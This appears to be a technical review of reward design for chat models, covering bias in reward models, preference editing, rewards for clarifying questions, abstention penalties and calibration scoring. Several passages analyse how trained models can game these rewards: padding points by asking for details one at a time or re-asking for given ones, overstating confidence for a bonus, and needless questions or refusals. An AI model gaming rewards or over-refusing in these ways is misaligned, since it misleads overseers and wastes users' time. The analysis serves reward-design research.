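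Skywork-Llama-8B is strongly biased against hedges, but training the chat model on its scores without a penalty didn't change the model's stated confidence. A strong bias in matched tests therefore doesn't always affect the trained model. Here, it may not have because few responses to the training prompts differed in how much doubt they expressed.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or moves the problem elsewhere. They construct four cases in which the original reward, the corrected reward and the true reward are identical on the test responses. The cases differ only in the chat model that training starts from, but they lead to four different outcomes. After training, a model writes responses unlike those in the test, and the correction may affect them differently.

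The remedy is to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to pick the best of many responses, and then examine the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery together, with at least two different starting models. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had shifted elsewhere. When they retested the projection method for length by picking the best of many responses, it improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the fifth.

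Fein and colleagues' projection changes what the reward model prefers, but they didn't train a chat model on the hedge-corrected scores, so the projection's effect on a chat model's hedging is still unknown.

### Editing preferences in plain language

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the reasons that a preference model infers from their choices. A language model reads many pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each option. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The researchers then find the direction that matches each dimension in the preference model's representation of the options.

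After someone makes a choice, the system shows what it would infer, for instance "You prioritize moral integrity". The person can delete the inference or change its strength. The preference model then looks for weights $\theta$ on the named dimensions that minimize

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

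The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them toward $\bar{\theta}$, the preferences the person confirmed or edited. $\mu$ determines how much the edits count.

About 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas and another 450 about films. Using named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people adjust the strength of each inference added another 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Letting them only confirm or delete inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The film group still preferred the edited summaries of their tastes, so approval of an edited profile is weak evidence that it is accurate.

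For hedging, this approach could separate reasons that a preference label combines. A rater who chose "250 mg" over "I'm not sure, but 250 mg is probably right" for its clarity might see "You like confident answers" and delete it. But Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test chatbot responses with people. Their system found 15 dimensions for such responses, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but none concerns confidence. The method also relies on people knowing their own reasons. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text would probably have sincerely denied that the tone had influenced them.

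### Paying for useful questions

Developers can also reward good questions directly if they know which details each request is missing. *When and What to Ask*, which introduces the AskBench benchmark, does this with a checklist of those details. Its full reward also covers the last turn, and the AI judge that awards the points also plays the user.

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers at a turn when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
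| Asks a question that covers nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of the items at once | +1.0 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

The penalty on the last turn prevents the simplest abuse, asking forever, but not others. If the points add up over a conversation, a model that needs two details earns 1.6 by asking for them one at a time and only 1.0 by asking for both together, which takes less of the user's time. The formula also doesn't exclude details the user has already supplied, so asking for them again could earn 0.8.

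The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests with missing details and another on requests containing a confident false claim. For the second copy, the checklist contained the errors to correct. In the table, a needless question is one the model asked after settling everything on the checklist.

| | Original | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
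|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details: answered correctly | 33% | 62% | 62% |
| Missing details: asked a needless question | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| False claims: answered correctly | 44% | 63% | 55% |
| False claims: asked a needless question | 0.8% | 21% | 46% |

Training on requests with missing details nearly doubled accuracy on such requests and only slightly increased needless questions. On requests with false claims, both trained models asked needless questions far more often than the original model. The study didn't test other point values, so it's uncertain how much of this comes from the values chosen.

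Another likely cause is that every training request had something wrong with it, so the models never practiced answering a complete request directly. On a separate test, the original model answered every clear task directly, while the trained models did so for 62.5% and 50% of them. These percentages suggest a sample of just eight clear tasks, so they are only a warning sign. The obvious remedy is to mix complete requests into the training and penalize the model for asking any question about them.

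### Counting wasted questions

The test of agents by Trinh and colleagues scores questions in a way that makes wasted ones costly. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

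If a task has five gaps, an agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one question and resolves one gap has 20% recall and 100% precision, so it scores 33%.

A model receives Ask-F1 only at the end of a task, so it gets little guidance about individual questions. For training, Trinh and colleagues therefore replaced Ask-F1 with smaller rewards. The agent gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

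These figures imply how many useless questions a person should put up with to find one gap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, or 0.55. If a question has a probability $q$ of finding a gap, asking raises the expected reward when $0.55q > 0.1(1 - q)$, or when $q$ is above about 15%. The agent should therefore ask even if five questions in six turn out to be useless. That may be reasonable when a mistake in software would do serious damage, but it would irritate someone who wanted a football score. Asking indiscriminately still lowers the total reward. In the example with 50 questions, the agent would gain 1.2 for its four useful questions and 0.8 for the gaps it found, but lose 4.6 for the other 46.

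Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3 32B twice, once on 120 database tasks and once on 120 coding tasks. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Each trained model also asked better questions in the other domain, though these gains were smaller. This suggests that the models learned something general about noticing missing details, instead of memorizing which details tasks in one domain tend to omit.

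Every task contained at least three gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would still ask questions when nothing was missing. It also needed annotators who knew exactly what they had removed, and in ordinary use nobody has a list of what the user forgot to mention.

### Penalizing needless abstention

Rewards for abstention need a penalty for abstaining too often. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 1 point for writing "I don't know" when a question has no answer, and 0 points otherwise. A question has a 30% chance of being unanswerable, and if it does have an answer, the model has a 40% chance of getting it right. Answering earns $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ points on average and abstaining earns 0.30, so the model should abstain, even though the question probably has an answer. If the model instead loses half a point for abstaining on an answerable question,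 the average for abstaining drops to −0.05 and the model should answer.

Abstain-R1, a method for teaching models to abstain on unanswerable questions, also penalizes them for abstaining on answerable ones. Removing this penalty raised the rate of false refusals. The penalty requires the developer to know in advance which training questions have answers. Setting it too high will bring back the guessing that the reward was supposed to stop.

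### Paying for honest probabilities

A model that reports how likely it is to be right leaves someone else to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Training a model to do this requires a reward that is highest when the model reports its true chance of success. A reward formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

RLCR (2025), short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, uses a well-known example called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If $q$ is the probability that the model states, and $z$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

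$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Take a model that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Honesty earns the most. In general, if the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

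The first term rewards better answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. The second term penalizes any gap between the stated and true probabilities, so always hedging or always sounding certain lowers the score.

PPO-C would push the same model toward a confidence of 10, because its adjustment is linear and lacks the squared term that makes 70% the best report.

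Training with this kind of reward requires the right answer to every question, but not the price of a person's time, which whoever uses the model can set later. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate when its probability of being right is below 75%, so this decision would go to a person. If labor becomes more expensive, the developer can lower that threshold without retraining the model. This works only if the reported probability is accurate, and it can't replace a clarifying question. A model could correctly report a 30% chance that "250 mg" is the right dose and still never ask how old the girl is.

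Overstating the probability by 20 points lowers the expected reward by only 0.04, so another reward in the same training run could easily outweigh the penalty. Suppose a preference-trained reward model adds a bonus of $b \times q$ for sounding sure, where $q$ is the stated probability. The expected total reward is then highest when the model states $p + b/2$, capped at 100%, where $p$ is its actual chance of being right. With $b = 0.4$, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the most reward by claiming 90%. A developer who combines the two rewards therefore has to correct the reward model's bias, or remove the stated probability before the reward model scores the response, as PPO-C does.
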